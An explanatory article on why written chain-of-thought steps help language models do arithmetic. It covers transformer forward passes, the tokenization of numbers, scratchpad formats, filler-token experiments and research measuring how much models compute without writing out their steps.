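# Why chain-of-thought helps language models do arithmetic, and what is still unexplained inside a single step

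## What does a language model have to compute when it does arithmetic?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question by predicting one small piece of text at a time. Unless it can use a calculator, it produces the digits of an arithmetic result the same way it produces words.

This works well for short sums, but it often failed for long ones until 2022, when researchers at Google showed that models could solve many problems previously beyond them if the prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, as Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* recounts. The intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is usually called *chain of thought*. It is not obvious why this should help a machine. People add on paper partly to spare their memory, but a computer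 can easily store a few digits. An explanation has to start from what happens inside the model between one piece of text and the next, and from what computation a sum requires.

### From text to the next token

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts text into *tokens*, the units that a model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model takes in all the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is a *forward pass*, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes.

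Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, give the standard description. Every token position has a vector, which is to say a long list of numbers. At first it represents little more than the token itself. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something and adds the result to it:

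vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The two outputs in the formula come from components that do different things. An *attention head* gives each earlier position a weight and copies a weighted mixture of their information into the current position. A *multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer* transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. In a model that reads numbers digit by digit, the 7 of 487 and the 6 of 356 are at different positions, so an attention head has to bring information about both digits to one position before an MLP layer can combine them.

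A language model has a fixed number of layers. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 94, and every forward pass goes through the same 94 whether the question is 2 + 2 or the product of two twenty-digit numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further restriction, that a head in layer 3 can draw on earlier positions only as they stand at layer 3. If the model computes a useful number at one position only by layer 60, the first 59 layers at later positions can't use it. But if the model outputs the number as a token, the number enters the next pass at the first layer, and all the layers can use it.

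### Column addition

The method of addition that children learn at school goes column by column from the right. Each column has a *column sum*, the sum of its digits before anything else comes in. To this one adds the *incoming carry* from the column on the right. The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and whatever is left over becomes the *outgoing carry* to the column on the left. In symbols, if a and b are the two digits and c is the incoming carry, the written digit is (a + b + c) mod 10, the remainder after division by 10, and the outgoing carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. It can never be more than 1, since 9 + 9 + 1 is only 19. For 487 + 356 the working looks like this:

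| Column | Digits | Column sum | Incoming carry | Total | Written digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 6 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 and 5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 and 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 843. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) divides the method into two tasks, adding the digits in the same position and carrying a one where necessary. The column sums are independent, so a transformer could compute them all in parallel. But each carry may depend on the one before, which matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

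People can start at the units because they choose the order in which they fill in the answer. A language model ordinarily writes the highest digit first. Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small model on addition and analyzed how it worked. They point out in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* that the question is complete only at the equals sign, and the very next token has to be the first digit of the answer.

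That digit can depend on everything in the question. Take 5678 + 4321. Every column sums to 9, there are no carries, and the answer is 9999. Now raise the last digit by one. In 5678 + 4322 the units sum to 10 and send a carry to the tens; the tens had 9 and now have 10, so they send one to the hundreds, and so on up to the top. The answer is 10000. One unit more at the far right has changed every digit, including the first, and has made the number longer. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, put it, the leading digit "depends globally on all the digits of the two summands." (One remedy is to train models to write the answer backwards, units first.)

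Columns whose digits sum to 9 make carrying difficult. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sorts columns by what can be known about the carry from the column's own digits. A sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, and a sum of 10 or more always does. A sum of exactly 9 produces a carry only if the column receives one from the right. With random digits, only one column in ten sums to 9, and four columns in a row do so once in ten thousand. A model could therefore get most sums right using only the next column or two to the right, without having a correct method for addition.

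### Long multiplication

Multiplication involves more work of the same kind. To multiply 12 by 34, one multiplies 12 by 4 to get 48 and 12 by 30 to get 360, then adds the two to get 408. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and also gives the method by columns. Each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other, and each product is added to the column for its place value. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and 1 is carried. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4.

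Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen single-digit products, and up to four of them fall in the same column. The carries can also be much larger than the 0 or 1 passed between columns when two numbers are added. In 9999 × 9999, the fourth column from the right totals 350 with its incoming carry, and it passes on 35. A digit in the middle of the answer depends on many products, both in its own column and, through the carries, in the columns further right, and none of these products appears in the question.

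### How numbers become tokens

Up to now the digits have been treated as though each were a token, and for some models they are.

We have so far treated each digit as one token, which is true only of some models. Older tokenizers chose their tokens from the statistics of their training text, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not, as *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains. Most newer ones either give every digit its own token or have tokens for numbers of several digits, typically up to three. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) lists Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral among the model families that do the first, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-R1 among those that do the second.

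A tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits can start from either end. From the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456, 7. From the right, it becomes 1, 234, 567, which keeps the groups in line with thousands and millions. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups from the right. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 appear to group from the left. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) lengthened a number one digit at a time and found that the token count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on. Groups that don't line up with place value cause additional errors.

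The tokens of the answer matter more here because they determine how much a model has to finish in one forward pass. Baeumel and colleagues give the example 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens must get all of 578 right in one pass, while a model with single-digit tokens needs only the 5 and can work out the 7 and the 8 in the next two passes.

To see whether this makes a difference inside the model, Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit sums, varying separately whether the question and the answer were written as digits or as whole numbers. Digits ran from the units upwards, so that no digit of the answer depended on a later carry. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity out of a model's internal activity, at the equals sign. In models that answered digit by digit, the probes could recover the next digit but did little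 better than chance on the other two. In models that answered with a whole number, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. The format of the question hardly altered this pattern, so what a model computes in a single pass follows the answer format fairly closely. The question format did seem to affect accuracy. Among the best versions of the models that answered with whole numbers, those that read the question as digits got 98.9% of sums right, and those that read it as whole numbers got 85.3%.

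### Direct answers, written steps and the single step

A *direct answer* is one that the model gives without first writing any intermediate results. Getting one from a current model can take some effort. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) turned off the models' reasoning setting and started each reply with the word "Answer:". Others limit the length of the reply. A direct answer does not always come from a single forward pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that an answer of *m* tokens takes *m* passes, but before each pass the model has written only the earlier tokens of the answer.

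The simplest way to get a model to write out steps is to ask for them. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes two prompts for the sum 684041602 + 386049129. One asks only for the result. The other gives seven steps, in which the model lists the digits of each number, reverses the lists, pairs the digits, adds each pair, handles the carries, reverses the list again and joins the digits into a number.

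A *scratchpad* is a chain of thought that records the steps of an algorithm in a fixed format, which models usually learn from training examples. In one format used by Lee and colleagues, the scratchpad for 128 + 367 has a line for each column with the digit and the carry. The lines give 5 and carry 1, 9 and carry 0, and 4 and carry 0, followed by the answer, 495.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without such a request because their developers have trained them to. The chain is often long, and the user may not see it. Each token in it requires one forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats a direct answer as the limiting case, in which a reasoning model's chain is empty.

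When a model uses a calculator or runs code, it writes only the expression or program. Other software does the calculation and returns the result as text, so a correct product obtained this way is no evidence about the model's own arithmetic. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model used a tool, and Bai and colleagues caution that some of the proprietary models that now multiply long numbers correctly may be using them.

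A *single step* is the computation that produces one written intermediate result with nothing else written in between, so the text does not show how the model gets from one result to the next. The step takes one forward pass if the result is one token. A longer result takes several passes, and the later ones can use the digits already written.

How much arithmetic goes into a single step depends partly on the format. In Lee and colleagues' scratchpad, each step handles one column. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tried a scratchpad that splits the numbers by place value and then immediately gives the final sum, which leaves nearly all the adding to the last step. The amount also depends on the model. In 2025, Bai and colleagues cited GPT-4 and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as models that failed to multiply two four-digit numbers. In 2026, Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B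 the same kind of problem, with ten solved examples and no room to write out its working, and it got 90.6% right. The same model solved almost none of the problems that chained five to seven operations.

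## How much do written steps help, and is it the steps or only the extra tokens?

Researchers first measured the benefit of written steps in 2021 and 2022, on models much weaker than today's. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers are still testing the explanations proposed at the time.

### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, 2021–2022

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models of several sizes to add numbers of one to eight digits. They trained some to give the sum directly and others to first write a scratchpad with the digit and carry for each column. Models above a certain size learned to add with the scratchpad, but even the largest, with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did not learn without it. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the models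 without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones.

The scratchpad, where the model writes the value of each term before the total, also helped with evaluating polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. After seeing four solved examples, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% of these problems right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it used the scratchpad.

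Nye and colleagues suggested several reasons for the improvement. A longer reply gives the model more computation, and a harder problem can have a longer reply. The model can also store an intermediate result in the text and look it up later, instead of holding everything in its internal activity. Writing a result down also rounds it off. The vector inside the model may be slightly wrong, but the token 6 is exactly 6, so small errors don't build up. Any extra tokens would add computation, even meaningless ones, but the model can only store and round results by writing tokens that state them.

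In most of these experiments, the models needed training before they wrote useful steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a large enough model needs only a few examples in the prompt. Their prompt contained eight word problems with the reasoning written out. In one, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the written reasoning is that the cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. For comparison, they used the same kind of prompt with only the answers.

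In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model no examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it for the final answer. In the table, the rows with eight examples are from Wei and colleagues, and the rows with none are from Kojima and colleagues. GSM8K and MultiArith contain word problems that take several steps, and SingleOp problems take one.

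| Model | Examples in prompt | Problems | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 8 | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 175B | 8 | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 8 | MultiArith | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| PaLM 540B | 8 | SingleOp | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3 175B | 8 | SingleOp | 90.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3 175B | none | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| GPT-3 175B | none | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |

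The models improved greatly on problems with several steps but not on problems with one. This is expected if writing helps by splitting up the work, since a one-step problem can't be split. The examples mattered less than the reasoning. On MultiArith, eight examples without reasoning raised GPT-3's accuracy from 17.7% to only 33.8%, much less than Kojima and colleagues' one sentence did.

Small models did not benefit at the time. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1% when it wrote out its reasoning, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought.

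### Which tasks gain

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *To CoT or not to CoT* that chain of thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, although it had become the usual way to prompt a model for any kind of reasoning. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, written reasoning added an average of 14.2 percentage points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

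Their own tests on GSM8K show how much models had improved in two years. GPT-4o scored 58.8% with direct answers and 95.8% with written steps. Llama 3.1 8B, about the size of the PaLM model that had scored worse with written steps, went from 18.5% to 85.4%.

Solving a word problem involves deciding what to calculate and then calculating it, and Sprague and colleagues tested which of these written steps improve. They had models turn each problem into a short Python program, which served as the plan. The model then either answered straight after the plan, worked through it step by step, or left it to a Python interpreter to run. Most of the gain over a direct answer came from working through the plan, especially in mathematics, and the interpreter usually did better still. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to solvers like the interpreter.

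With written steps, GPT-4o solved 95.8% of the original GSM8K problems but only 60.3% of a variant with larger numbers. Larger numbers don't change the plan for solving a problem, so most of the drop probably comes from the calculation. Writing steps helps a model calculate, but the model still has to be able to do each step.

None of this settles why the steps help. Sprague and colleagues note that a reply with reasoning uses more computation than a direct answer, and that a fair comparison would give both the same amount.

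### Dots, equations and reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues had already tried to separate the steps from the computation. They changed the examples in the prompt so that the model would write something else in place of the reasoning, or write the reasoning in the wrong place. These are the scores, in percent, of LaMDA 137B, another Google model, on four sets of word problems:

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
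|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

Dots did not help at all, and neither did reasoning written after the answer. The reasoning has to come before the answer, which counts against the idea that a prompt full of reasoning helps simply by activating relevant knowledge.

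Writing only an equation gave most of the benefit of full reasoning on SVAMP and ASDiv, about half on MAWPS, and none on GSM8K, where the problems are harder. In one GSM8K problem, a man plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first half and 25% more in the second. LaMDA wrote the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave 6 as the result. When it wrote in sentences, it first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, and then reached the correct total of 9. So the steps also helped a weak model work out what to calculate. This was a smaller part of the benefit for the stronger models that Sprague and colleagues tested.

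The test with dots has a weakness, because the number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation, so the model usually wrote far less than it would have in sentences. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, then replaced the chain with *filler tokens*, which are meaningless tokens, in this case dots. The filler ranged in length from nothing to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise on any of the tests and fell slightly on some.

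But written reasoning helped much on only one of the eight tests, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, where it raised the score from 28% to 43%. On the others it added less than 5 points or lowered the score, which left little gain for extra tokens alone to reproduce. The finding that extra tokens alone gave no benefit in arithmetic therefore rests mostly on AQuA and on the word problems that Wei and colleagues tested.

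Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the model used what it had written. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 0.3 × 0.24, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead. The written reasoning mattered most where the model could not answer without it. On AQuA, the model's answer after the full reasoning differed from its answer without it more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

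### Teaching a small model to use dots

These models may have been unable to use filler because no transformer can, or only because they had never learned to. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) settled this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a task well suited to filler. The model gets a list of short numbers and must decide whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every place. The numbers 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

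A long list contains many possible triples, and to answer directly, the model has to account for all of them. With dots, it can divide the work among the dots' positions. An attention head brings two of the numbers to each dot's position, where an early layer adds them and a later layer searches for a third number that completes the triple. At the end, the model only has to check whether the search succeeded at any dot.

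Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on this task. On lists of twelve numbers, its accuracy was 66%, close to guessing, when it answered directly and 100% when dots came before the answer. So extra tokens can improve accuracy even when they are meaningless.

The model had trouble learning to use the dots, though. In the successful runs, half the training examples had the sums of the pairs written out where the dots would go. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots only, with lists of fourteen, it stayed at about 71%, no better than without them. It also failed to use the dots when the written examples were chains in which each step depended on the result of the one before. Most human reasoning has this dependence, so ordinary text seemed unlikely to teach a language model to use filler. Pfau and colleagues thought the large models of the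 time probably could not use it, and they expected integer addition to be too simple in structure to show a benefit.

### Repeats and filler in recent models

By the end of 2025, some large models could benefit from filler without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this on arithmetic. He generated 3,000 expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. One of them is

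`(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))`

where `//` means division rounded down. On paper, one would work out −35 × 23 = −805, divide by 30 and round down to get −27, multiply by −68 to get 1836, and subtract that from −65 to get −1901. Then 77 + 56 is 133, and 133 + 1901 is 2034.

Greenblatt gave the model ten solved examples and told it to answer immediately with only the final number. For Anthropic's models, he also started the reply with "Answer:", so that the model had to write the result next. He then varied what came between the problem and the answer. In one version, he repeated the whole problem several times. In another, he followed the problem with numbers counting up from 1 and told the model that these filler tokens were there to give it extra space.

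Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, got 46.2% of the expressions right when it saw the problem once. It got 55.1% when the problem appeared twice, 59.9% with five copies and 60.4% with ten, and further copies made no difference. Counting to 100 worked nearly as well, but counting to 1,000 was slightly worse than that. Other models varied a great deal:

| Model | Problem once | Ten copies | Counting to 100 |
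|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

Nine of the 17 models in this comparison showed no clear gain from repeats. The models that gained were mostly those already good at answering directly. Unusually, repeats helped Gemini 3 Pro a lot, while counting made it much worse.

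Greenblatt ran the same tests on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests. Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right when answering directly and about 51% with either repeats or filler. Counting, dots and nonsense Latin worked about equally well as filler on these problems.

A reader suggested that the prompt might simply make the model expect to get the answer right. Greenblatt tested this by promising the model filler tokens and then leaving them out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with no mention of filler. When he included the filler without explaining it, the model scored 50.4%. The improvement therefore came from the tokens rather than the promise of them.

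Greenblatt's expressions involve much more arithmetic than the earlier tests, and he thinks filler may help only with the arithmetic, even in word problems. His data are consistent with this but don't establish it.

### What a filler position can and cannot do

Meaningless filler tokens can help because the model runs all its layers at every position, including the filler positions. Each position can use information from everything before it, so filler after a problem gives the model more positions at which to work on that problem. Repeating the problem has the further advantage that every position in the second copy can use information from the whole problem. In the first copy of the expression above, the model reads the −35 before it has reached the 23.

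Filler tokens add parallel computation, but they don't add layers. In Greenblatt's example, the sum of 77 and 56 doesn't depend on any other result, so the model can compute it at any time. The other five operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. If the model writes −805, it can use all its layers for the division. With filler, it has no written result to read back, so it has to complete the whole chain in one pass through the layers, however many dots there are.

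It is slightly surprising, then, that filler helps with such expressions at all. One possible reason is that some operations have parts that can be computed in parallel. Multiplying 35 by 23, for instance, takes four single-digit products that don't depend on one another. Greenblatt's scores can't show whether the models used the extra positions this way.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what happened at the filler positions inside two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was a short system of equations whose variables had meaningless names, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. On problems like this, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3 had gained almost nothing from filler on Greenblatt's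 expressions, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the model. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the computation at the filler positions uses the question.

Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate values with the *logit lens*, which converts the vector at a middle layer into token probabilities as though it had come from the last layer. Without filler, the values appeared one after another at the position of the answer, with the early ones in earlier layers and the final result in later ones. With 25 dots as filler, the same values appeared in the same order of layers, but spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that working with filler looks more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like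 a written solution, but they caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

A model may not use a value in its answer even if researchers can read that value out of its internal state. To test whether the model uses it, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value (the 81 in the example). They copied the model's internal state at the filler positions from one problem into the other. This changed the answer 35% of the time. In 6% of cases the model gave the other problem's answer, and far more often that answer became much more likely but still wasn't the most likely one. So the model uses what it computes at the filler positions, although the copied values usually disrupted the calculation instead of redirecting it.

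Another task was to compute sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon (74 + 6). When the model got these wrong, the logit lens still tended to show the two numbers at the filler positions but not their sum, so the model had recalled the facts and failed at the addition.

Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, can write the filler itself, rather than being given it in the prompt, when told not to reason in words. On the systems of equations, it got 28.7% right with no filler and 45.8% after writing 25 numbers in sequence. Some of the benefit of an ordinary chain of thought could therefore come just from having the extra tokens, and a reader couldn't tell this from the chain.

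### How much models can do without writing

Such tests cover only a few kinds of problem. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more generally how much models can do without written reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and AI safety. For each model, they estimated how long a person would need for questions that the model answers correctly half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. By their central estimate, this time has doubled every 373 days as newer models have come out.

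That rate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues had measured human times for only some of the questions, and an AI model estimated many of the rest. As a check, they also measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve a question with written reasoning. GPT-5.5 could solve questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time on this measure was 437 days. For comparison, they cite a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks where models may write out their reasoning. They think most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

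The three-minute estimate is a poor measure of arithmetic ability, because some of the questions test only recall and the human times assume a calculator. A person with a calculator can multiply two long numbers in a few seconds, but a model that has to answer at once may still get the product wrong. The estimate may also be too low for some models, since reasoning models have little practice at answering without reasoning first.

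### How much of the gain needs content

Separating the benefit of the steps from that of the extra tokens requires scores for the same model on the same problems with a direct answer, with filler and with written steps. Greenblatt's test on competition problems comes closest to this comparison. Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when answering directly, about 51% with filler and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler gave about 6 points, roughly an eighth of the 45-point gain from written reasoning. The filler was much shorter than the reasoning, but more of it would probably not have closed the gap, since counting to 1,000 gave 51.5% and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%.

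On Brauer and colleagues' equations, filler accounts for a larger share of the gain. Dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, a gain of 30 points, while written steps could have added at most 69. These problems have only four operations, and the model could evidently often do them all in one pass through its layers. Longer calculations need more operations done in sequence, which extra positions can't provide, so most of the gain there should depend on the intermediate results that the model writes down.

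## How does a written procedure cut a long calculation into single steps?

The most detailed addition scratchpad that Lee and colleagues tried leaves a model very little to do at any one point. In their format, the working for 487 + 356 is:

```
[4,8,7] has 3 digits.
[3,5,6] has 3 digits.
[4,8,7] + [3,5,6], A=[], C=0, 7+6+0=13, A->3, C->1
[4,8] + [3,5], A=[3], C=1, 8+5+1=14, A->4, C->1
[4] + [3], A=[4,3], C=1, 4+3+1=8, A->8, C->0
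[] + [], A=[8,4,3], C=0, END
8 4 3
```

A is the answer so far and C is the carry. After each column the model drops the two digits it has just used, so the digits it needs next are always at the ends of the two lists. The line for the tens takes these operations:

| What the model writes | What it has to read | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| [4,8] and [3,5] | The two lists in the line above | Copy all but the last digit |
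| A=[3] | A=[] and A->3 in the line above | Put the new digit in front of the answer so far |
| C=1 | C->1 in the line above | Copy |
| 8 and 5 | The ends of the two lists | Fetch two digits |
| 1 | C=1 | Copy |
| 14 | 8, 5 and 1 | Add two digits and the carry |
| A->4 | 14 | Take the last digit |
| C->1 | 14 | Take what is left over |

Only one row involves adding, and the three digits it needs come directly before it in the text. Everything else is copying and bookkeeping.

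### A multiplication, cut coarsely or finely

A procedure can cut the same calculation into larger or smaller steps. In Lee and colleagues' scratchpad for 12 × 36, the model multiplies the whole of 12 by 6 and then by 3, so 12 × 6 = 72 is a single step. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, used a finer format with a line for each pair of digits. Applied to the same product, it gives:

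```
Calculate 12*6
2*6=12, digit 2, carry 1
1*6=6, digit 7, carry 0
Result of 12*6=72
Calculate 12*30
2*3=6, digit 6, carry 0
1*3=3, digit 3, carry 0
Result of 12*30=360
Add up partial results: 72+360
72+360=432
The final result is: 12*36=432
```

| What the model writes | What it has to read | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2*6 | The last digits of 12 and 36 | Fetch two digits |
| =12 | 2 and 6 | Multiply two digits |
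| digit 2, carry 1 | The product 12 | Split into digit and carry |
| 1*6=6 | The other digit of 12, and the 6 again | Fetch and multiply |
| digit 7, carry 0 | The product 6 and the carry 1 | Add the carry, then split |
| 72 | The digits 2 and 7 and the last carry | Concatenate, last digit first |
| 2*3=6 and 1*3=3, with their digits and carries | The digits of 12 and the 3 of 36 | The same operations again |
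| 360 | The digits 6 and 3, the last carry and the 0 of 30 | Concatenate and add a zero |
| 72+360 | The two partial results | Copy |
| =432 | All the digits of both | Add two whole numbers |
| 12*36=432 | The question and the last sum | Copy |

In two places, the model has to do work that the text doesn't show. In the third line, it writes 1*6=6 and then the digit 7, having added the carry of 1 without writing that sum down. It also adds the partial results without working column by column, and writes the highest digit first. This is easy for 72 + 360, but in Zhu and colleagues' example, 3773 × 6821, the last addition is 3097633 + 22638000. The model therefore still has to write a long answer directly, which a scratchpad is supposed to avoid.

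Adding two *n*-digit numbers takes *n* column sums. Multiplying them takes *n*² single-digit products, which is 4 for two-digit numbers and 100 for ten-digit numbers, and then the model has to add *n* partial results. If the written procedure splits the work finely enough, longer numbers require more arithmetic steps without making each step harder.

However, the copying in the addition scratchpad above grows faster than the arithmetic as the numbers get longer, because every line repeats the remaining digits and the answer so far. The lists in the column lines contain a total of 18 digits for two three-digit numbers and 630 for two twenty-digit numbers, although the longer sum has only 20 columns to add.

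### Four formats for the same sum

To see how much the format matters, Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. It had six layers, 10.6 million parameters and one token per character. They compared four formats:

| Format | What the model writes for 487 + 356 | Training examples needed | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 843 | Still only about 85% right after 10,000 | 13 |
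| Reversed | 348 | About 2,500, or over 4,000 | 15 |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then 843 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | The full working shown above | 1,000 | 281 |

Reversing the digits of the answer took the fewest training tokens to teach the model to add. The more detailed formats needed fewer examples, but each example was much longer. Multiplying the number of examples by the tokens per example gives about 281,000 tokens for the detailed scratchpad, 128,000 for the simplified one, and roughly 40,000 to 60,000 for reversed answers. (Lee and colleagues give two different figures for the reversed format.)

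The plain and reversed formats contain the same digits, so nearly all of the difference in how well models learn them comes from the order. In plain order, the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of the question. In reversed order, the model can work out each digit from the two digits in its column and the incoming carry, and this local rule is easier to learn.

The reversed format doesn't state the carry, but the model can work it out from the column it has just finished. If the column's digits are 7 and 6 and the model wrote 3, the total was 13, so a 1 carries to the next column. This works even for digits that sum to 9, which are the difficult case in plain order. If the model wrote 9 for such a column, no carry came in and none goes out. If it wrote 0, a carry came in and another goes out.

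Lee and colleagues tested whether their models depended on earlier digits in this limited way by replacing the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and letting the model write the third. The model trained on reversed answers got the third digit right 81% of the time and was never off by more than 1, as one would expect if it added the digits in the column correctly and took only the carry from the earlier digits. The model trained on plain answers was within 1 of the right digit only 62% of the time.

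The formats also made a large difference to pretrained models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3 on 1,000 additions each. Davinci, the largest, got 34% of sums right in the plain format, 80.9% in the reversed format, 88.7% with the simplified scratchpad and 99.5% with the detailed one. Ada, the smallest, got 0.3%, 6.3% and 0.6% in the first three formats but 99.8% with the detailed scratchpad, so model size hardly mattered when the steps were small enough.

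The results were less consistent for subtraction, where Davinci got 84.8% right in the plain format but only 66.0% in the reversed format and 15.4% with the simplified scratchpad. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model first had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers. The detailed scratchpad again brought accuracy to 99.5%.

Writing out steps helps only if the steps are easier than the original problem. Lee and colleagues also tried scratchpads for square roots, using Newton's method, in which every step contains a division. These scratchpads helped much less than the ones for addition, subtraction and multiplication.

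Two subtraction scratchpads illustrate the same point. In one, the small model first decided which number was larger and swapped them if necessary. In the other, it subtracted column by column and corrected for a negative result at the end. The first version did considerably worse, and most of its mistakes were in comparing the numbers, the only step that requires looking at both as a whole.

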